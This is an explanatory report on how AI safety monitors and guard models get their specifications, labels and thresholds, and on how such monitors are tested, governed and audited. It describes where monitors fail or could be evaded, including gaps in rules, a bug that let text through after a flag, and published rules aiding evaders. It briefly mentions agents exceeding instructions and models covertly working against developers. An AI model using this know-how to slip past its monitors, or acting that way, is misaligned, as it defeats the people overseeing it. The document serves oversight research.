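| Form | Fixed by training | Changeable without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Category list (Llama Guard) | The sense of harm learned from labelled examples | Categories, descriptions and examples in the prompt; the threshold |
| Constitution (Constitutional Classifiers) | The boundary learned from the generated data | The threshold |
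| Run-time policy (gpt-oss-safeguard) | The way the model interprets a policy | The whole policy and the output format |

Editing a constitution has no effect until the developer generates new data and retrains the classifiers. This takes longer than editing a prompt, but a language model can do most of it, and retraining can also change the classifiers' decision boundary. A developer using a category list can edit the prompt in seconds, but people would have to review thousands of examples to correct the underlying training labels.

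### Gaps, conflicts and vague words

Llama Guard's six categories don't include privacy. If an assistant gives a customer somebody else's address, the reply breaks none of the guidelines, so a guard that applied them perfectly would allow it. Inan and colleagues call their list a sample and don't claim that their labels fully cover even this policy.

Developers also leave out some categories on purpose. The harmless list in Anthropic's chemical-weapons example includes "creating a bomb" and "planning a school shooting", because the classifiers are meant to detect only chemical-weapons requests. Other safeguards have to stop these dangerous requests, so operators can't rely on the classifiers as a general safety monitor.

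Rules can also conflict. The same constitution lists "data on how to access chemical laboratories" as harmful and "accessing a college laboratory" as harmless. A student's question about how to get into her college's chemistry laboratory at the weekend fits both descriptions. The two lists don't specify which label is right, so the model that generates the training data might label such questions either way.

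Vague wording causes similar trouble. Llama Guard's guidelines prohibit statements that "could help people plan or engage in violence", which might or might not cover a detailed history of a bombing. But a precise rule can also be a bad one. If a user mentions an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources violates the guidelines. Labellers could apply this rule consistently and still mark a kind and sensible reply as unsafe.

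### One loan question, two readings

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which a vague term led to opposite verdicts. A user asked an assistant to explain, for educational purposes, exactly how its bank's algorithm assesses the risk of a loan. The assistant replied that it had no access to any bank's algorithm and gave a simplified example of how such a model works.

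The researchers asked language models whether replies like this one complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its assistants should behave. One rule restricts regulated advice, including financial advice. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reply complied because it was educational and disclosed nothing confidential. OpenAI's o3 judged that it broke the rule by giving financial advice without a disclaimer or a recommendation to consult a qualified adviser.

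The dispute seems to be about how broadly to read the word "advice". It could mean only telling a particular person what to do with their money, which the reply does not do, or it could include any detailed guidance on a financial subject.

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on such replies and 70% of the labellers use the broad reading. The ideal score for every such reply is 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 flags them all, while a threshold of 0.9, chosen to limit false alarms, passes them all. The threshold therefore determines which reading of "advice" the monitor applies, although whoever set it was probably thinking about the reviewers' workload.

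With a run-time policy, the verdict depends instead on which reading the monitor applies, so replacing the underlying model could reverse the verdict even if the policy text stays the same. A clearer policy can prevent this. The example policy in *CourtGuard* prohibits recommending specific investments or financial strategies without a disclaimer and explicitly allows general educational information, so the loan reply would probably pass. If the developer prefers the broad reading, the policy should state that educational examples also need a disclaimer.

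### Measuring disagreement among readers

Reviewers can look for ambiguous rules by giving several judges the same cases and checking where they disagree. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 5,000 replies against the Model Spec. Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for it:

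$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P$ is the average agreement between pairs and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if every judge flagged replies at random at the overall rate. Here $P$ is about 72%. The judges flagged 40% of replies on average, so $P_e$ is $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$, and kappa is 0.42. The judges achieved less than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules, not to judges overlooking something. No judge was consistently stricter than the others across contexts, so a developer couldn't remove the disagreement just by adjusting for each judge's severity.

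Disagreement can also show which rules need attention. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude assistants. Five open language models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. Two rules, on universal equality and on "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", divided the models in more than 85% of conversations.

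These figures sound worse than they are, because one dissenter among five is enough to count. If each model independently departed from a common reading just 13% of the time, the panel would be divided in half of the cases. He and colleagues also use a measure that takes account of how evenly the panel splits. If $p_y$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$, the entropy is

$$D=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$$

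Entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous, 0.72 when five judges split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

### Generating cases where principles conflict

Ordinary conversations may rarely bring two principles into conflict, so Zhang and colleagues generated cases that do. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real use, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, then two more versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. Removing failed attempts left over 410,000 scenarios.

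Twelve assistants from four companies answered the requests. Claude Opus 4 rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), using a scale written for that request. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the ratings for whichever of the two values divided the assistants more.

Five of the assistants were OpenAI models. The three judges checked these models' answers against the Model Spec and decided each verdict by majority vote. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each type. An answer counts as failing if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

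| Scenarios | All five answers pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve assistants | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five different answers all fail, there may be no answer that the specification would accept. In a separate sample, all five failed in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. If the models in the bottom row failed independently and equally often, all five would fail in only about 0.2% of scenarios. Something must make these scenarios hard to answer within the rules, though it could be a habit that OpenAI's models share.

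The cases suggest that the specification is often at fault. For example, when a request is potentially dangerous but could also serve legitimate research, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

Examining only the cases where models disagree can miss conflicts within a specification, because the models may all respond the same way. For example, all of the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that the refusals broke the specification's rule to present any point of view on request, but the specification also requires accuracy.

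Zhang and colleagues designed the test for assistants, but it also exposed errors in a monitor. Comparing Claude Opus 4's answers with Claude Sonnet 4's showed that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which protected Opus 4, had blocked many harmless biology questions, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The test was much less likely to reveal harmful requests that the classifiers missed, because the models that wrote the scenarios refused to write many of the dangerous ones.

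### Borrowing rules of legal interpretation

Courts have long had to apply vague laws to unforeseen cases. A study by He and colleagues tested whether courts' methods would make language models more consistent. It used twelve strategies based on legal practice, including narrow ones that keep to a rule's literal text and broad ones that follow its purpose. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read some rules narrowly.

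The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told every model to use the same strategy. Across 5,000 conversations, entropy for each rule was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no strategy. Not every strategy helped with every rule, so a developer would have to test the strategies on each rule.

They also tried rewriting rules to make them clearer. One language model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the twelve strategies. The researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. Entropy on five rules started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.10.

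One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised rule only requires that it "not promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Read literally, the original rule prohibits a reply that contains only a pasta recipe, since the recipe doesn't discourage torture, while the revised rule allows it. Most of the test conversations probably had nothing to do with torture, so this difference may explain much of the improvement.

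But the revision also removes a duty. If a user praises torture, a neutral reply breaks the original rule but may satisfy the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who cared about that duty would disagree. He et al. acknowledge that verdicts can become more consistent without matching what the rule's author intended. They also used the same model to choose and test the new wordings, so other models may still disagree about them.

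The models in these experiments judged whether a reply complies with a rule, as a monitor does. But the rules came from an assistant's constitution, and the researchers did not test a trained guard or a deployed monitor. He and colleagues discuss two other legal devices that would be easy to try on monitors. A hierarchy of rules could determine which list takes priority when a request for laboratory access matches both. Using precedent would mean giving the monitor earlier decisions on similar cases. Similarly, including a few examples in the prompt improved Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's test set.

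### Regression tests after each change

A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after every change to check that what worked before still works. Sharma and colleagues recommend such tests because a new classifier can be better overall but worse against one kind of attack. They offer this as practical advice and note that they have not confirmed all of their recommendations in controlled experiments. Karne's results support this recommendation, since hard negatives hurt performance on only some of the test sets.

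How to test a monitor depends on what the developer has changed. If the model is new, the policy and the test cases should stay the same. For example, *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for coding agents, gives four models the same policy and the same 927 prompts. If the policy is new, some of the old labels will be wrong, so the developer has to decide in advance which verdicts should change. *LPG*'s deletion test does this for one rule at a time. *LPG* also shuffles the order of the rules, which should not change any verdicts.

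When a category has few test prompts, the test gives a clear warning only if the monitor gets much worse. Suppose a developer retrains Llama Guard and reruns the 22 or so self-harm prompts in its test set. Only prompts whose verdict changes provide evidence about whether recall has risen or fallen. If three go from caught to missed and none go the other way, the decline could easily be a peculiarity of those prompts, because three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. At least six changes, all in one direction, are needed to bring that probability below 5%.

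The test should also cover the system around the monitor. During Anthropic's trial with outside testers, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the content correctly. A software error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Rerunning the classifier on saved text would not have revealed the error.

### Learning from users' reactions

All of these methods start from rules that somebody has already written. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looked for failures that nobody had thought of. Language models reviewed past ChatGPT conversations, using only data from users whose settings allowed it. They looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether something ChatGPT had done might be the cause. They explained each problem with quotations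 and rated its severity from 0 to 7, and the system grouped similar cases. Because the models reviewed the conversations afterwards, they could not stop a reply.

One case closely resembles that of the deleted branches. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether it should delete particular cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and provided no backup. The user ran the macro and complained that it had deleted all of their data. A monitor that read only the request and the code could have missed the mistake, because the user's intent became clear only when they objected.

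Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This makes them a good place to look, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If the mood worsens in a share $d$ of conversations, and violations are twice as common there as in the rest, the share of all affected conversations that the search covers is

$$\frac{2d}{1+d}$$

The search covers about 10% of the conversations with violations if $d$ is 5%, and a third if $d$ is 20%. The doubling may also be partly due to conversation length, since a longer conversation has more room for both a violation and a change of mood. Sheahan doesn't mention adjusting for this.

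In a separate test with labels from human experts, more capable judges found more of the real problems and rated their severity more accurately. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. OpenAI included more problems in that test than occur in normal use, so the results don't give the rate of false alarms a reviewer would face in practice.

The search can reveal gaps in the specification because it starts from the effect on the user rather than from a list of violations. In one conversation, ChatGPT kept helping a user who wanted to make a girl cry, while the user grew anxious about whether she would reply. The Model Spec's rule against negativity towards individuals protects the girl, but it doesn't address the harm the judge also found to the user. OpenAI could consider whether to add a rule, and the conversation could become a regression test.

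But the judges examined this conversation only because the user was upset. If he had enjoyed himself, the search would probably have missed it, though the girl would have been no better off. In another case, ChatGPT polished a request for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch" because the judges had taken pleas written for someone else as signs of the user's own distress.

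Many serious failures produce no complaint. A sycophantic answer pleases the user, and so does dangerous help that the user asked for. If an assistant gives one customer's address to another, the first customer isn't part of the conversation, and the second may not notice the mistake. Insecure code may work well for months before anyone exploits it. Judges could find some of these cases by also reviewing a random sample of conversations in which the mood stayed the same. For the rest, they would need information from outside the conversation, such as customer records or later reports of security breaches.

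## Who reviews and governs the specifications?

When OpenAI's search found ChatGPT helping a user make a girl cry, the Model Spec had no rule about the harm to the user himself. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether to add one. A trained monitor depends on at least five such decisions: what counts as a failure, which errors are worse, who labels the examples, where to set the threshold, and who may change any of these.

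### The decisions and who makes them now

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight requires an organisation to assign particular people to it and train them. They divide oversight into layers and illustrate them with medical software. A radiologist who corrects one faulty report oversees the software in real time. A designer who notices the software's accuracy drifting can retrain it, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining.

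The same division is useful for judging proposals about monitors. A reviewer can overturn a flag, but the monitor will repeat the mistake unless someone changes its rules, labels, loss or threshold. The table gives examples of who currently makes these choices.

| Decision | Example | Who made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | Claude Code's monitor doesn't check edits to files inside the project | Anthropic |
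| Which errors cost more | False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks when setting the Gemini probes' thresholds | The researchers who built the probes |
| Who labels | Meta's red team labelled the examples for Llama Guard | Meta |
| Where the threshold sits | An operator can move Llama Guard's threshold without retraining it | Whoever runs the guard |
| Who may change the rules | OpenAI's head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel can propose changes to its governance framework | OpenAI |

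The last row comes from a secondary source, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, and concerns a company-wide framework rather than the rules of one monitor. Developers' documents tend to name senior officers for decisions at that level. Choices about labels and error weights appear mostly in research papers, as things the research team did. A research team may well be the best judge of a loss function, but choosing a weight of ten to one also involves a non-technical judgment about how many missed attacks are acceptable for the sake of ordinary users' convenience.

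Oversight above the research teams is looser. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all three company policies it compared expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither body would normally see a change to one monitor's labels unless someone raised it.

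### Publishing the rules, separating the teams, asking the public

Publishing a specification lets outsiders check whether it covers a given failure. For example, anyone who reads Llama Guard's six categories can see that privacy is missing. But outsiders can't tell from the text what the monitor learned. After researchers deleted rules, DynaGuard still flagged most of the cases that had broken them, so a company could publish new rules while its monitor kept enforcing the old ones.

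A useful version history would link each version of the specification to the labelled data, the loss, the threshold and the traffic used to set that threshold. The traffic matters because the threshold's false-positive rate and recall hold only for that traffic. With this history, an investigator could tell whether a miss came from a rule, from training or from a later change to the threshold.

Having different people write the rules, train the monitor and test it helps only if the testers can look for failures the rules omit. Suppose the rules omit 20% of real failures, and the monitor catches 95% of the rest and none of the omitted ones. A test built from the rules will show a recall of 95%, although the true figure is 76%. A separate team using the same rules would get the same wrong answer. The testers need authority to include failures that the rules don't mention, and someone who controls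 the labels must be required to respond.

Public consultation could settle what counts as a failure, but the result also depends on how the developer uses the answers. If the developer adopts the majority view, every reply of a disputed kind gets the same label. If the developer keeps each person's verdict as a separate label, the threshold determines whose view the monitor applies, as with the two readings of "advice" in the loan example. A strict threshold could then lead the monitor to apply a minority view.

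The public could also say which errors are worse, and the developer could use that answer to set the monitor's threshold. Few people could answer sensibly without knowing how many harmless requests each threshold would block, so the developer would have to publish those figures first.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have a history of using such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability and makes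 the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes the guidelines in more detail. The document for each run should explain how training avoids rewarding misbehaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors watch it. People and automated tools review the training data, and the developers adjust the graders that score the model. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

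Most of these measures concern the monitored model. Reviewing its datasets and graders can correct what that model learns, but doesn't affect what the monitor learns. The guidelines' standard for monitors is high recall on known types of misbehaviour, which a monitor could meet while missing every unlisted type.

The guidelines do provide one way to question the monitor's own objective. Another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The dissenter could ask, for instance, why the monitor's training data contains no examples of agents weakening tests. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. A leader who found the team's answer inadequate could halt training until someone fixed the labels.

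A safety case could also expose gaps unrelated to training. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack because no misalignment monitor was running on the evaluation. If the team had had to list the monitor covering each activity, a reviewer could have noticed the gap before the evaluation began. This depends on reviewers reading the document critically, and they have an incentive not to delay a run that their company wants to finish. Under its guidelines, OpenAI tries to offset that incentive by including safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible.

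OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August the rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watched. Treating unresolved alerts as real is cautious, but the rule applies only after a monitor has raised an alert and doesn't change how the monitor's training weighs misses against false alarms.

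### Outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research organisations. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.
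- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's study could most directly influence a monitor's training objective, because every failure it finds that the monitor missed could become a labelled example. METR can sample the training runs and set its own priorities within the agreed terms, so it doesn't have to start from what the monitors flagged. OpenAI also plans a broader METR assessment of the monitors, but the two organisations had agreed to it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

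An earlier collaboration shows that outside testing can extend to a developer's internal rules. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to internal policy frameworks and to monitoring models, including their chain of thought. The institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's fixes ranged from changes in policy enforcement to retraining a model, though it's unclear whether the retrained model was a monitor.

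Critics say the new assessors have too little access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

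These limits matter more for a review of specifications than for a test of a finished monitor. An assessor can measure recall with a set of test cases and a copy of the monitor, but has to talk to the people involved or read what they wrote at the time to find out which cases the labellers argued about, or why someone moved a threshold. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

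### A monitor trained on one person's decisions

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes making one identified person the owner of a monitor's labels. It describes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which every AI agent has an entry in a legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or organisation. Legal instruments, such as contracts written partly as executable code, define what the agent may do.

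A checkpoint compares each of the agent's acts with these instruments before the act happens. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person. The system records each escalated act with the person's decision, gradually building a set of labelled examples for cases the written clauses don't settle.

Blycha and colleagues expect a machine learning component to train on this record continuously. It could then deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or demand further approval whenever the responsible person would have done so. It could not approve anything in that person's place, override a fixed clause or give the agent more authority than the instruments allow. The instruments would set its objective, so it would get no reward for getting the agent's work finished.

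This affects the training objective more directly than any of the other proposals. But the component also learns the person's mistakes, and training can make them worse. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a responsible person does no better and the component learns to predict that person's decisions, its ideal score for refusing such a command is 0.136. With a threshold of 0.5, it would refuse none of them, although the person refuses about one in seven.

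A careful person has the opposite effect. Someone who refuses 80% of dangerous commands would train a component that refuses all of them, assuming it can't tell the refused commands from the approved ones. The threshold makes the component always do what the person usually does, which removes occasional lapses but also means that it repeats the person's usual mistakes every time.

AULA partly protects against tired reviewers. Its instruments limit how often the agent may escalate, and too many escalations lead to a narrower scope for the agent or a second approver. Each approval also carries a person's name, so a company can trace careless ones. But an approval that nobody questions becomes a training label even if it was careless. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and a named approver with more cases than they can read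 would be in that position. Blycha and colleagues accept that the quality of the person's judgement is outside their design.

The record also leaves out anything the clauses don't escalate. Blycha and colleagues discuss an example from Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), in which an agent makes an online business profitable through dubious practices. Prices that mislead customers could comply with a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. If no clause escalates them, the responsible person never sees them and the component gets no label. AULA can add a check that compares prices with a written standard such as "not misleading", but somebody then has to specify what counts as misleading.

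If the responsible person does see the prices and keeps approving them, the labels will contradict the contract. The contract forbids misleading customers, but a component trained to match the person's decisions will learn to accept these prices. Having the instruments govern the objective solves this only if someone checks the decisions against the instruments before training on them.

A mistake can even become a written rule, because when the person consistently approves one class of act, the component can propose an amendment that allows it without escalation. The person needs to approve the amendment only once. Suppose ten approvals in a row count as consistent. If the decisions are independent, a person who refuses dangerous acts 13.6% of the time has a 23% chance ($0.864^{10}$) of approving ten in a row. At the 5% refusal rate that Anthropic's testers showed late in their sessions,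 the chance is 60%.

Apart from such amendments, the ban on widening authority limits the damage. If the component has learned to object to nothing, the agent still has only the authority it already had, and the fixed clauses still apply. When an agent deals with another organisation, that organisation's checkpoint also evaluates the act independently. The component may run on a different model from the agent's, which reduces the chance that they share a weakness, but a different model trained on the same decisions will still learn the same person's errors. All of this is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to measure how well the layers of safeguards work together.

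A company that adopted the idea could reduce the inherited error by having a second person decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first decision. Disagreements would show which labels depend on who decides. The sample should include acts the clauses allowed, since the ordinary record can't show what the clauses miss.

### What the law requires

Current legal duties mostly require developers to assess risks and describe their controls, and leave the training of monitors to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a document explaining how its practices align with the California act and the EU code.

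That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models the company has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. The qualification matters because the July attack began in an internal evaluation. Blockport reports that OpenAI assesses the framework at least once a year and reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. An operator can change a monitor's threshold in minutes, so periodic reviews are useful only if the company also records the changes made between them.

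Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a more specific duty for people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or employment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) criticises the Act for not clearly defining the oversight it requires, and says the code of practice doesn't define it either. Standards bodies will have to define it.

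Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents a failure before or while it happens, from oversight, which often detects and corrects failures afterwards. A person who approves decisions a computer has already made may provide neither if the organisation treats approval as a formality. A monitor that rarely flags anything would easily meet a standard that only required a human to review each flag.

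Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its new outside assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord therefore seems to have influenced at least one company's actions, but it imposes no legal penalty on a company that abandons its assessments.

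Courts may define adequate monitoring before legislators do. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If the case reaches judgment, the ruling could show what level of monitoring a court considers sufficient. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies can no longer call harm from their agents unforeseeable, because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions. Such lawsuits could also make companies reluctant to keep or publish the incident logs that their monitors learn from.

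In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. The company has since proposed that rival developers adopt shared checks, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the pass mark or how a developer would show that it had met it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

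thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body by early 2027. The body could set common requirements for what a monitor's test set must contain. But if the companies that build the monitors also write the standard, the standard may leave out the same failures that the companies do.

### Does disclosure help evaders?

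A developer who publishes a specification tells everyone what the monitor looks for, including people who want to evade the monitor. Publication may also put the specification into the training data of the models the monitor is meant to catch. But it also lets outsiders point out omissions, and correcting them reduces misses.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on who causes the failures. Let $a$ be the share of failures caused by people or models that would exploit the published details, and let $d$ be the resulting rise in the monitor's miss rate on those failures. Let $r$ be the fall in its miss rate on all other failures, thanks to outside corrections. Publication reduces the total number of misses when

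$$(1-a)\,r > a\,d$$

If $a$ is 10% and $d$ is 30 percentage points, corrections have to reduce other misses by more than 3.3 points. If $a$ is 90%, no correction could be large enough. (The calculation counts every failure equally and assumes that corrections don't help against evaders, so it is somewhat pessimistic.)

The case for publishing the rules is therefore strong for a monitor like Claude Code's, which Anthropic tuned to catch excess initiative and honest mistakes. An agent that misunderstands "clean up old branches" isn't trying to exploit the rules. The case is much weaker for a guard against chemical weapons, because most of the dangerous requests come from people who want to get past it.

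A developer could also publish the categories, the reasons for them and a history of changes, but show thresholds and test cases only to assessors who agree to keep them confidential. The UK institute's work in 2025 followed this pattern. Such assessors can still inform the public. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

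### Shared assumptions and overloaded reviewers

Outside assessors may have the same blind spots as the developer. They often come from the same field, use the same public test sets and judge cases by the developer's rules. They may also rely on similar AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than people.

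Assessors can avoid some of these assumptions if they have enough time and can examine raw records. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but further analysis showed that they could. A shorter investigation might have reached the wrong conclusion. Assessors from other fields would also help, since a bank's fraud investigator might recognise failures that neither OpenAI nor an AI safety organisation had thought to label.

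The remaining objection is that people can't keep up. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In the earlier example of a million actions, the monitor raised 10,089 flags. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 336 hours, and 99% of that time would be spent on false alarms.

Supporters of AULA reply that people should make more of their decisions in advance. In 336 hours, reviewers could spend almost 17 hours on each of 20 rules, and every rule would apply to all million actions. This is a better use of reviewers' limited attention, and it lets them change the training objective. But if a reviewer approves a bad rule, the monitor repeats the mistake in every case the rule covers, whereas wrongly approving a single command is only one mistake. Reviewers would have to spend some of the hours saved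 checking a random sample of the actions that the rules allowed.
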